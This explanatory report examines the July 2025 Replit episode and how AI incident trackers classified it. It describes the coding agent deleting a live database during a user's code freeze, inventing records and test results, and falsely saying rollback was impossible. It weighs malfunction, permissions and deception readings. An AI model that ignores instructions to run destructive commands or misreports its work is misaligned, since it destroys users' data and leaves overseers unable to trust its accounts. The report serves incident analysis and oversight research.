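# How the Replit agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025 was classified by AI incident trackers

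## The episode in brief and the classification problem it poses

In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an application that a customer, Jason Lemkin, was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, and its replies afterwards wrongly described the data as unrecoverable. Several organisations that collect reports of AI failures recorded the episode but labelled it differently, partly because of how such an agent works and partly because of how the organisations assign labels.

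Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Replit began in 2016 as a website where beginners could run code in a browser. Today, according to Platformer, a user types a sentence and the agent designs, writes, tests and hosts the application. Lemkin was about a week into his project, and had declared a freeze on all changes, when the agent ran a command that deleted records on some 1,200 executives and about as many companies. When he questioned it, the agent apologized, saying it had "panicked" and broken his instructions. It also falsely stated that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called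 the deletion unacceptable. In a post, he announced an automatic separation of development and live data, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without making changes, as Fortune reported. In the same post, which NDTV reproduced, he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

### How a typed instruction can fail to protect a database

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write code and run commands on a user's project. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines the wider class, LLM agents, as programs in which a language model decides which tools to call and acts on the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also includes two other parts in its description of an agent. These are the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding,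 ordinary code that carries text between the user, the model and the tools.

These parts run in a loop. The scaffolding combines the standing instructions, the user's messages and the output of earlier commands into one long text. This text has to fit into the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at a time. The model then writes a continuation. If the continuation is a command, the scaffolding runs it, adds the result to the text and starts again. If it is a message, the user reads it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, built a bare version for their experiments, with three tools (run a database statement, list what the database holds, file a report) and a limit of 15 rounds. Replit's agent can do much more, but it works on the same principle.

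An instruction in the context window is more text for the model to process, so it can make some continuations less likely but can't rule any out. The model generates its messages about what the agent has done the same way it generates commands, and nothing in the agent's loop forces those messages to match the state of the database.

The agent also combined two companies' work. According to The Stack, Lemkin's sessions ran on Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Replit supplied the scaffolding, tools and permissions around them. A label that blames "the AI" therefore leaves it unclear which company has something to fix.

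A code freeze is a period, often just before a release, when nobody on a software team may make changes. A team can back it with a technical lock that rejects changes from anyone. Lemkin only typed his freeze as instructions to the agent, without a lock. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* describes, from his screenshots, a standing rule against unapproved changes in a project file named replit.md. Two days later, he concluded in a post that The Register quoted that apps like Replit offer "no way to enforce a code freeze".

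A production database is the live data store that a running application depends on. Developers normally try out changes on a development database, a separate copy whose loss would cost little. In July 2025 Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production, as Heise reported, so the agent's everyday building work took place on the live records. SaaStr, in its own account, concedes that it had never imagined such an arrangement. ("Production" may flatter the project. Lemkin described the application as a demo, though with real data in it, and The Stack thought the word rather grand.)

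Replit's documentation now describes a different platform, in which each application has separate development and production databases. The agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes, but the platform flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

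Replit has also changed how rollback works. Its platform saves snapshots of a project, called checkpoints. According to the quick-start guide in use in July 2025, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback would discard everything done after a checkpoint, "as well as any database changes". Neon, which hosted Replit's development databases until December 2025, explains that a checkpoint pairs a saved version of the code with a branch of the database, a copy fixed at that moment, and that a rollback replaces the current database with that branch. Under the present rules, which Replit describes on a separate page, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects it, and restoring the production database requires a separate procedure. A classifier should judge the agent's statement about rollback by the July 2025 guide, because today's rules would make the statement look less wrong than it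 was.

### What coding an incident involves

An incident tracker is a database, monitor or study that collects reported AI failures and labels them. Two of the best-known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Both group news articles from several outlets under one title per incident, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes, but they set different thresholds. The AI Incident Database admits any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and as a hazard if the system could plausibly have done so. The Replit case is close to the boundary between the two because the deleted database was later recovered.

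Before coding an incident, which means assigning it to the categories of a classification scheme, someone has to decide what counts as one incident. Under the AI Incident Database's rule, as restated in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), one harmful event or continuous episode is a single incident, and later developments such as lawsuits or recalls are part of it. The database follows this rule in recording Lemkin's case as *Incident 1152*, with one description that covers the deletion, the fabricated test results and data, and the false statement about rollback.

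The rule doesn't settle how to count repeats. Two days after he reported the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had broken the freeze again in the first exchange of the day. That could be a second incident, a continuation of the same episode, or a "variant", a category that *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced so that editors could file recurring events under the first incident of their kind. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved both where a single incident begins and ends and whether a recurrence adds to the count.

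*Whose Risks Count?* uses a language model to group records from several trackers and instructs it to keep records apart when in doubt, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, while failing to merge them only leaves a duplicate. The same asymmetry applies within an episode. If a single label covers both a deletion and a false statement, one of the two is left out of the statistics.

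Public trackers rely mostly on press reports to classify incidents. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident databases depend on voluntary disclosure and so usually lack the material that would show a cause, such as an agent's activity logs or written reasoning. Lemkin posted screenshots of the Replit incident, but not his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Without an original trace, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) reconstructs four steps of the deletion from public reporting. It uses placeholder times and marks the model's decision step "opaque". Even the basic facts in such reports need checking. Wang and colleagues compared 253 records of agent incidents with the most detailed source they could open and corrected 76, usually for a number, a date or a model's name.

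The classifier then fills in the fields. Sidhu and colleagues explain that some schemes cover why an incident occurred and others cover what harm it did. The causal scheme of the MIT AI Risk Repository, for instance, has fields for the entity that caused the event, intent and timing, while a companion scheme sorts cases into seven domains of risk and 24 subdomains. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme marks each label as "known" or "potential", so a classifier can record a suspicion without asserting it. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, supports this assumption. It found that some kinds of incident are structurally ambiguous and that uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable.

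### Three readings, and several acts

If the incident is read as a malfunction, the system failed to do what Replit built it to do because it wasn't capable or reliable enough. The agent misjudged the state of the database, ran a destructive command, and then gave a wrong answer about recovery. Replit and its model supplier would then have to make the agent more reliable and better informed about the platform it runs on.

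Under the permissions reading, the platform was at fault because it let the agent take an action that should have been technically impossible. Masad leans toward this reading in his post, where he uses the phrase "should never be possible". The repairs are all outside the model and consist of separate databases, production credentials that the agent cannot reach, and human approval before anything destructive runs.

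Lemkin went further when he reported the deletion, writing in a post quoted by Gizmodo that the agent "hid and lied about it". A more careful version of this reading treats the episode as deception-like behaviour, meaning output that misleads a user in a way that appears to serve some end, such as covering up a mistake, without assuming any inner intent. If this reading is right, developers need to train models against misleading output and monitor for it, and users need to check an agent's reports against the database itself. The main alternative is confabulation, in which a model produces a fluent false statement without access to the facts and without any aim of misleading. The false statements would then be classed as a malfunction.

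The readings can all be true at once. Ezell and colleagues attribute an agent incident to a series of causes. Design and training choices predispose the agent to fail, circumstances such as excessive access to tools set up the failure, and finally the agent makes an error in understanding or decision. Fixing any one of these does not require denying the others. SaaStr's own list of what went wrong includes items that fit each of the three readings: the shared database and the agent's direct access to it, the violated freeze, "AI Deception and Hallucination" as a single item, the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and the absence of a planning-only mode. Kaya and colleagues observe that in this case and two later ones, the instructions did not stop the agent and a layer beyond its reach saved the data. That is a good argument for permissions as a remedy,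 but it does not rule out a faulty model.

A scheme that allows only one label per episode needs a tie-breaking rule for episodes with several causes. Wang and colleagues state that when a report names several causes, they record the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target". Such a rule tends to pass over earlier causes, such as permissions. Yet when the same researchers rebuilt the Replit case as an experiment, they set out to test the effect of sharing a database between development work and the live site. Both choices are reasonable for their different purposes, but someone who reads only the label would not learn about the shared database.

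The episode also involved several acts that raise different questions. According to The Register, Lemkin's complaints began before the deletion, with fake data, fake reports and false statements about a software test. The deletion, the statement about rollback and the confession followed. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines the case as an insurer might, treats two of these acts separately. In its analysis, the agent's access to production data shows that the platform did not technically enforce its limits, and the agent's misstatement about recovery means that investigators have to rely on logs, database state and backups instead of the agent's account.

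Loose permissions can explain the deletion, but not the agent's false statement about rollback, which affected only what Lemkin believed and which an agent without access to production could still have made. Deception doesn't describe the deletion well, because wiping a table misleads nobody. The harder question about the deletion is whether the agent overrode an order in its context window or failed to apply it. The agent's confession came from the same process as the false statement about rollback, although it reads like an admission of motive and several press reports repeated it as one.

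## Establishing what happened and what was only claimed

Most public information about the episode comes from Lemkin, who posted about his project on X almost daily and attached screenshots of his exchanges with the agent. Replit's side comes from a post by Masad, a spokesperson's statement to a news site and a few product announcements. The agent's account is available only as text in Lemkin's screenshots. Each item can therefore be graded as shown in a screenshot, stated by Lemkin, stated by Masad, or stated only by the agent.

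How much a screenshot proves depends on what the agent is said to have done. A genuine screenshot shows that certain words appeared on Lemkin's screen, and Masad did not question the screenshot's authenticity in his reply. When the agent is said to have made a false statement, the screenshot shows the statement itself, and other evidence is needed only to show that it was false. But a screenshot of the agent admitting that it deleted a database shows only that the agent said so, and someone who can see the database has to confirm the deletion.

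### From the first posts to the last freeze violation

Lemkin began building on 10 July 2025, according to *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), an article on a security company's blog that goes through his posts day by day. The earliest post The Register cites is a blog entry from 12 July, in which Lemkin admired a prototype he had built in a few hours.

Rebholz reports that by 13 July the agent had added fake people to the app's database and was overwriting the database without asking. Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, describes the same behaviour by "day four", along with fake reports and a fake algorithm that made the app look as if it worked. On 14 July Lemkin complained about made-up data again. On 15 July he began isolating each day's changes to protect what he already had.

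On 16 July the agent wrote that it had made up test results. It had used hardcoded data (values typed into the program) where the test needed the real data. Its output also described it as "lazy and deceptive". Lemkin was still enjoying Replit, and in a post around the same time he called it the most addictive app he had ever used.

He spent much of 17 July arguing with the agent. In the post that most news reports quote, he wrote that it "was lying and being deceptive all day", covering up bugs with fake data and reports and lying about a unit test (a small automatic check on one piece of code). He had the agent write an apology by email and found lies or half-truths in that too, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025). In a post the next day, he recalled that he and the agent had still rewritten core pages and made them much better by the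 end of 17 July, and that the agent had then deleted the production database.

Nobody has published a record of the deletion itself. Lemkin first asked whether Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now", which suggests that he came back to an app with no data. Fast Company likewise reported that Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, returned to the project, and found the records gone. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, reprints that passage, which opens the Fast Company article.

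According to the agent's account, which Heise quotes from the screenshots, it ran the command "npm run db:push" without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. Judging by its name, the command runs a script that changes the database's structure to match the one described in the code. Tianzhou (2026) writes in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, on the blog of a company that sells database tools, that it "dropped every table". If the agent's account is right, the database looked empty before the command ran, perhaps because something else had emptied it or a query had failed. The only evidence for this order of events is the agent's own text.

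It is also unclear when the freeze began. Lemkin and the agent rewrote pages on 17 July, so he must have declared or renewed the ban on all changes after that work. The closest thing to its wording is the standing rule in replit.md, which Tianzhou quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent quoted the same words back to Lemkin.

On 18 July Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its offences in bullet points. When he asked it to rate their severity on a 100-point scale, it answered 95. The agent also told him that a rollback would not work, which he disproved by trying one.

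Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces another post dated 18 July, in which Lemkin said he was "back at it" and taking more care with his rollback points, but still could not make a freeze hold "for more than a chat or two". He had also complained about ignored freezes before the deletion, so the violation he reported on 20 July was one of several. None of the reports describes what the agent changed on the 20th. Lemkin kept going that day until he found, in The Register's words, that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database.

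### Where the accounts conflict

Reports put the deletion on either 17 or 18 July. Lemkin numbered each day, and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates Day 4 to 13 July, which makes 17 July Day 8 and 18 July Day 9. Gil puts the deletion on Day 8, while Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered it on Day 9. Lemkin's "Day 9" post, dated 18 July, begins its account with "Yesterday".

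Tianzhou gives the most precise time for the command, 4:26 in the morning, but names no time zone. Servers often keep time in UTC. If this one did, the command ran at 9:26 in the evening of 17 July in California, where Lemkin's investment fund has its office. If the time is local, Lemkin was up very late, as Rebholz tells it. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* slightly supports the earlier time, because it dates the "Day 7" post to 16 July and the first alarmed post about the database to just over a day later. The evidence can't date the command more exactly than the night of 17 to 18 July. The AI Incident Database uses 18 July, which is defensible as either the UTC date or the local date.

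Time zones probably explain another discrepancy. The Register dates the "Day 7" post to 17 July, a day later than Futurism does, and the "lying and being deceptive" post a day later than TechTarget does. Its dates for the successful rollback (19 July) and the further freeze violation (20 July) may also be a day late by Californian time. That would fit Lemkin's post of 18 July, in which he was already back at work, and would mean the data was missing for less than a day.

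The agent deleted a database. Several outlets wrote "code base" instead, including NDTV, The Cyber Express in *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), and ITPro in *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*, which uses both terms within two paragraphs. Lemkin wrote "database" and Masad wrote "data from the production database", and neither claimed that the agent had deleted the code. Another common phrase, "the company's entire database", overstates the loss, because the database served one app and held business contacts.

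The loss was not permanent. In a post that The Register dates to 19 July, Lemkin wrote: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." This contradicts CPO Magazine's report that the agent had "irrevocably" deleted all of his work, and the statement in Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* that the data disappeared "without warning or rollback". Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fast Company credited Replit, while Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, wrote that Lemkin recovered it manually. The simplest explanation is that he used Replit's rollback feature himself. Nobody has reported whether every record came back.

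Lemkin told Fortune that he should not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database", and that if he had challenged this he would have found that "it was wrong". He was more likely disputing the agent's claim that the data was gone for good than the deletion itself, which Masad confirmed. A classifier who took the remark literally could conclude that no deletion happened.

#### Did the invented records cover up the deletion?

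According to the dated posts, the agent was inventing people by 13 July, four days before it deleted the database, and test results by 16 July, one day before. The posts don't support the sequence given by Geeks Around Globe, which would make the case look much worse. In that account, the agent deleted the database, did not alert Lemkin, and then generated fake users, false test results and logs to make everything look normal.

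The figure of 4,000 invented records comes from a video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn. The Register mentions the video without dating it, so the fake records could date from after the deletion. But the deleted database held about 2,400 records by the agent's count, and none of the first-hand statements describes the 4,000 as a replacement for them. Lemkin's complaint was that fake data covered up bugs. This evidence doesn't refute that allegation, which concerns events other than the deletion.

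He also accused the agent of hiding the deletion, writing in the post that it "hid and lied about it". The evidence for this is thin, because the reports quote no message in which the agent denied deleting the data, and when he asked it directly, it said yes. He could have meant the output stating that the database appeared empty, if the agent wrote that after emptying the database and left out its own part. He could also have meant the false statement about rollback, which concealed a remedy rather than the deletion.

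#### What the eleven warnings were about

In the same video, Lemkin said, "I explicitly told it eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this." The Register quotes the remark directly after mentioning the 4,000 fictional people, so "this" appears to mean inventing data. SaaStr's own account links the eleven warnings to the code freeze.

The video gives a small clue, because Lemkin said in it that AI safety had become more visceral to him "after a weekend of vibe hacking". That could be the weekend of 12 and 13 July, which matches the first invented people, or that of 19 and 20 July, which matches the later quarrels over the freeze. The Register's version seems a little more likely because it keeps the remark next to what he was discussing. SaaStr's page should be the better source, but it switches between "we" and "Lemkin" and repeats the agent's "panicked" in its own explanation, so it isn't a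 purely first-hand account. Even SaaStr applies the warnings to unauthorised code changes. Neither version has Lemkin telling the agent eleven times not to delete the database, so a classifier shouldn't cite the number as if he had.

#### Numbers that come from the agent

The figures of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies come from the agent's message admitting the deletion, which Tom's Hardware quotes with a plus sign after the second number. SaaStr's account has the same plus sign, so its writer probably copied the figures rather than counting the recovered records. The figures may still be right, but the reports that give them don't say how many of the records described real people. The agent had been adding invented people to the database, so the figures may include some of them.

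At least one detail in the confession is wrong. The agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", but Lemkin had been using it for about eight days. The analysis of the false statements covers whether the rest of the confession is credible. The score of 95 out of 100 was not based on a defined scale, and it shows only what the agent replied when Lemkin asked for a number.

### What Masad confirmed and promised

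Masad replied on X on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". (Gil dates this apology to Monday the 21st, but copies of the post carry the earlier date.) The deletion has the strongest evidence of any act in the episode, because Masad's company ran the system and he confirmed it.

He confirmed less than some reports suggest. Geeks Around Globe, for example, reported that he confirmed the agent had violated the user's explicit instructions. In the quoted parts of the post, he acknowledged the "'code freeze' pain" but did not discuss the invented records, the test reports or what Lemkin had told the agent.

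His post contained several commitments, and one item that the press mistook for a commitment:

- Replit had started rolling out "automatic DB dev/prod separation to prevent this categorically". Staging environments, which are rehearsal copies of a live app, were "in the works".
- Replit already had backups, with a "one-click restore for your entire project state". Geeks Around Globe lists this among the improvements that followed the incident, and SaaStr also describes it as newly implemented. Masad wrote of it in the present tense, and the July guide that The Stack quoted already promised a rollback that included database changes.
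- The agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", in the words that TechTarget quotes, and Replit was rolling out a fix. This is the only explanation Masad offered that bears on the false statement about rollback.
- Replit was working on a "planning/chat-only mode" in which users could "strategize without risking your codebase". Tom's Hardware took this to mean that a freeze command would now stick. Masad promised no such thing, and SaaStr pointed out that the new mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes".
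- Masad named no amount for Lemkin's refund. Lemkin had earlier reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and more than $200 for one further day.
- Replit would conduct a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened and how we can better respond".

Lemkin answered, "Mega improvements - love it!" He had posted two days earlier that he would never trust Replit again, but by 22 July he planned to stay with it.

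Replit launched the separation of databases first, as a beta for new apps, with other users to follow. It was therefore not initially the universal safeguard that Masad's "categorically" implies. Replit later announced the planning-only mode as Plan Mode, in a post that the news aggregator PulseAugur lists.

A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that separating the development and production databases had "always been possible", but that the developer had to configure it by hand. In its launch announcement, as PulseAugur lists it, Replit said its apps had until then used a single database. Both can be true if the default was one shared database and a knowledgeable user could set up a second. Lemkin, who was not a programmer, had the default. The spokesperson's version shifts some of the fault from the platform to the customer.

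Replit doesn't appear to have published the promised postmortem. The nearest thing is a 589-word company blog post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blogs, dates to July 2025. Judging by Plushcap's summary, the post is a product announcement that presents the checkpoints, the separate databases, the agent's better use of documentation and the coming chat-only mode, and mentions Lemkin's lost data as the kind of problem these features should prevent. The summary mentions no log, no sequence of commands and no finding about why the agent acted as it did.

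Masad also gave Fast Company an interview, headlined "What really happened when AI agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database". The magazine wrote that the incident had not been "a catastrophic software failure" and concluded that people who build software by chatting with an agent may overestimate it. Briefly's *Replit CEO*, a summary of the interview, nevertheless repeats that the agent tried to conceal its error, without citing a message in which it did so.

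### The acts and the evidence for each

The table lists the acts in chronological order. A split grade means the act itself is better supported than the details usually reported with it.

| Act | Date | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented records | By 13 July, and again on later days | Lemkin's posts, which Rebholz and Gil follow; his video for the figure of 4,000 | Stated by Lemkin |
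| False test reports | By 16 July; new complaint on 17 July | Lemkin's post about the unit test; the agent's admission that it used hardcoded data | Stated by Lemkin; the method stated only by the agent |
| Deletion of the production database | Night of 17 to 18 July | Posts by Lemkin and Masad | Stated by both; the command, the "panic" and the record counts stated only by the agent |
| Hiding the deletion | 17 or 18 July | Lemkin's "hid and lied about it"; no quoted denial by the agent | Stated by Lemkin, without a message that shows it |
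| Claim that rollback was impossible | 18 July | Lemkin's post; the screenshots that Heise describes; the successful rollback | Shown in a screenshot, going by Heise; its falsity stated by Lemkin and consistent with Replit's July guide |
| The agent's confession, including 95 out of 100 | 18 July | Screenshots that Tom's Hardware and others quote | Shown in screenshots; its account of motive stated only by the agent |
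| Further freeze violation | 20 July, perhaps 19 July in California | Lemkin's post, which The Register quotes | Stated by Lemkin; the change itself not described |

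## How the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor classified it

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both treat the episode mainly as a malfunction. A human editor wrote the database entry's title and description, and a language model chose its category labels. Language models wrote almost everything in the OECD entry. The editor's text fits the evidence best. The OECD's text contains one claim that is wrong and another that the dated posts don't support.

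### What the editor wrote

Daniel Atherton edited entry 1152 for the AI Incident Database. He wrote in the title that the agent "Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze", resulting in a loss of production data. In the description, he wrote that it also "incorrectly claimed rollback was impossible". The successful rollback supports his judgment that the claim was false, but he does not say why the agent made it.

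The entry's restraint is deliberate. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use words like "reportedly" where the evidence calls for them and to avoid reproducing a source's rhetoric. It also says that the database records public allegations and doesn't rule on every factual claim. This version of the guide dates from more than a year after the Replit entry, but it builds on established editorial practice, and the entry largely fits it.

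Atherton's word "unauthorized" is the one most likely to mislead a classifier. In computer security, it often describes an action that bypassed an access control. The Replit agent bypassed none, because only Lemkin's typed instruction forbade the command. The word accurately describes the agent's breach of that instruction, but someone searching the database for access control failures could misread it. They could also mistake the "active code freeze" in the description for a technical lock.

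The entry is also inconsistent about the damage. The title and the last sentence of the description both refer to data loss, but the description also mentions a delayed recovery, so the data must have been recovered. A reader who sees only the title would assume that the data was never recovered.

The better argument for counting the temporary loss as an incident is that it caused brief harm, since Lemkin lost access to his data and spent time getting it back. The case would be hard to classify as near harm on the grounds that rollback averted the harm. Atherton and McGregor define a near-harm event as one that some factor outside the system stopped, and they usually exclude cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Rollback is a built-in feature of Replit.

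The fields for the parties involved are the weakest part of the human-edited text. They list the same six names as both developer and deployer, but only Replit is an organisation. The others are products or general classes, such as "Replit AI agent" and "Enterprise AI systems", which belong in a separate field for implicated systems under the current guide. Anthropic is missing, although the guide defines a developer to include a company that supplied or trained the technology, and The Stack reported that Lemkin's sessions ran on Anthropic's models. A search for incidents involving Anthropic would therefore miss this one.

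Lemkin is listed only as a harmed party, though he could also be listed as a deployer, which the guide defines to include anyone who "intentionally used the system" in the event. The harmed parties also include the database's end users and developers who use Replit in production, but none of the first-hand statements describes harm to either group.

### The labels a language model chose

Five labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository's two schemes appear below Atherton's text, under the heading "Machine-Classified". The domain is 7 (AI system safety, failures and limitations) and the subdomain is 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness). In the causal scheme, the entity is AI, the timing is post-deployment and the intent is unintentional.

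The AI Incident Database publishes definitions of these labels and the number of incidents that carry each one. It defines deployment as use by end users and not just by developers, so the post-deployment label is correct for Lemkin's case. But the label hardly distinguishes his case from others, because 958 of the 988 classified incidents carry it.

The entity field matters more. It is "AI" when the risk comes from the system's own decisions or actions, and "Human" when it comes from things people did, such as choosing poor training data or using a system improperly. Replit's decision to keep development work and live data in one database was a human decision. A classifier who considered it the main cause would have good reason to choose "Human". The model assigned "AI", which in effect leaves out the permissions reading, and the scheme doesn't allow a second value to record it.

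The intent field records whether a source presents the risk as "an expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". The definition doesn't specify whose goal. Its example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone "intentionally programmed to act deceptively", so the intention there is the programmer's. Nobody has accused Replit of programming its agent to deceive, so "unintentional" is correct on that reading. If the goal can be the AI's own, the answer depends on why the agent made its false statements, which is disputed. The label therefore isn't evidence that the agent didn't mean to mislead Lemkin.

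#### Why 7.3 and not 7.1

The scheme assigns each incident to one subdomain. If the deletion is the main event, domain 7 is the natural choice. Of its five subdomains, only 7.1 and 7.3 could apply, because the others cover capabilities that could cause mass harm (7.2), difficulty in understanding how a system reaches its decisions (7.4), and the welfare of AI systems (7.5).

Subdomain 7.3 covers systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", which exposes them to "errors and failures that can have significant consequences". Subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers systems that "act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals or values", especially those of designers or users. Under the definition, this behaviour may arise during development, for example when a system learns to exploit its training signal,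 and the AI may then use deception "to seek power, self-proliferate, or achieve other goals".

The title of 7.1 requires that the AI pursue a goal of its own, and the press reports attached to the entry don't identify one behind the deletion. Even in its confession, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, the agent cited panic and a "catastrophic error in judgment", which sounds like incompetence. The first sentence of 7.1 does fit the deletion if read literally, because Lemkin wanted no changes and the agent made one. But nearly every serious failure conflicts with what the user wanted, so on that reading 7.1 would cover most of 7.3.

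Several other passages support classifying the incident under 7.3. The Register calls the advice about rollback a "big mistake". The Cyber Express quotes a Replit spokesperson who discusses the episode in terms of hallucinations, which the company tries to reduce by improving prompts and giving the model reliable context. In the same article, machine-learning engineer Kriti Goyal describes even the untruthfulness as a kind of performance failure, saying the agent had "failed at following instructions and being truthful".

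The reports also contain evidence for classifying the incident under 7.1. The Cyber Express quotes the agent as saying "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it", which describes disobedience more than misunderstanding. Tom's Hardware writes that the agent apparently tried to cover up what it had done. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) has the strongest passage, quoting Lemkin as saying in his LinkedIn video that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". A classifier who accepted that would also have to change the intent label, but it is weak evidence because Lemkin was paraphrasing another of the agent's confessions.

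The model's input may not have included that quotation. The database numbers reports in the order it adds them, and the articles from Tom's Hardware, The Register and The Cyber Express are numbers 5577, 5578 and 5593. Cybernews is number 6113 and The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) is 6126, so both were probably added later. The entry doesn't give the date on which the model assigned the labels. If the model assigned them before the later articles were added, the plainest allegation of deliberate lying did not affect the labels.

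The model also put 253 of the database's 261 domain 7 incidents in 7.3, which leaves at most eight for the other four subdomains together. Most failures may well belong there, since the press mainly reports systems that got something wrong. But when a label covers 97% of its domain, a reader can learn little from it about the Replit agent beyond the fact that something failed.

None of the reports quotes text that would have justified 7.1, such as a log in which the agent acknowledged the freeze and then gave a reason for overriding it, or a message showing that it knew a rollback would work before it told Lemkin otherwise.

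If the episode had been split, the agent's statement about rollback would have fit subdomain 3.1, which covers systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". Because 3.1 specifies "inadvertently", the classifier would have had to decide whether the agent was mistaken or deceptive in order to choose between 3.1 and 7.1. The whole entry received one label, based on the deletion, so the classifier did not have to make that decision.

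#### Presented by whom?

The entity, timing and intent fields are all defined by how a risk "is presented". This wording fits the scheme's origin in the MIT repository, which collects risks from existing documents. Someone coding a document can record how its author framed a risk without deciding whether the author was right. When coders apply the same fields to news, they should record how journalists framed the event.

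By that standard, "unintentional" is a strange label. Two of the five headlines attached to the entry say the AI went rogue, and the other three say it lied or told "fibs". The articles themselves are more mixed (Tom's Hardware puts "lied" in quotation marks), so the model may have based the label on their text. Or it may have classified the event independently of the coverage, which would be sensible but isn't how the fields are defined. The label is best cited as a language model's interpretation of press coverage.

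### How the classifier works

The labels come from a tool that Simon Mylius built while he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the tool sends Claude Sonnet two requests per incident. The model answers the first by summarising the press reports, identifying the harms, and assigning the domain, subdomain and causal labels. It answers the second by rating how severe each harm was.

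For the severity rating, Mylius gives the model only a structured list of harms, because he found that commentary in the original articles contributed to wrong classifications. The first request doesn't filter out this commentary, so words like "rogue" and "cover up" can influence the labels that matter most for the Replit case, although they don't seem to have led the model to label the incident intentional.

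The tool stores a short justification for each decision. The database's entry on the Replit case shows the labels but not the justifications. According to Mylius, the separate AI Incident Tracker site shows the reasoning for each incident, so someone who wants to dispute the 7.3 label can start there. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which hosts the tracker, also provides a confidence rating and severity scores for ten kinds of harm.

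Mylius presented the tool as a proof of concept. His spot checks suggested that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and he advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative. The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, and the MIT AI Risk Repository still warns that some labels probably don't match what experts would choose.

The model that classified the incident may also have been involved in it. As of June 2026 the tracker was still using Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two models that The Stack named as running Lemkin's sessions. Nothing suggests that this affected the labels, and the articles from Tom's Hardware, The Register, Cybernews and The Cyber Express don't name the agent's model, so the classifier couldn't have identified it from them. To rule out an effect, an organisation could run the same reports through another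 company's model.

### The pilot against human experts

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) was the tracker team's first published comparison of this method with expert judgement. The team chose ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw press reports and classified each incident, using the same instructions as the language model and no outside knowledge. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label.

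The team tested eight models against the consensus, including the one in use. For categories without a natural order, it counted exact matches. For ordered scales, it also used quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random ratings would score about 0.

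| Scheme | Judgements compared | Result with the original instructions | Shown in entry 1152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (entity, timing, intent) | 30 | Every model comfortably above the agreement between the two reviewers | Yes |
| Domain | 10 | Most models close to the reviewers' agreement, one clearly above it | Yes |
| Subdomain | 10 | Some models short of the reviewers' agreement, by about one incident | Yes |
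| Harm severity | 100 | Several models at or above the reviewers' agreement, itself only "fair" (kappa 0.31) | No |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 | Four of eight models worse than chance; reviewers' agreement "moderate" (kappa 0.56) | No |

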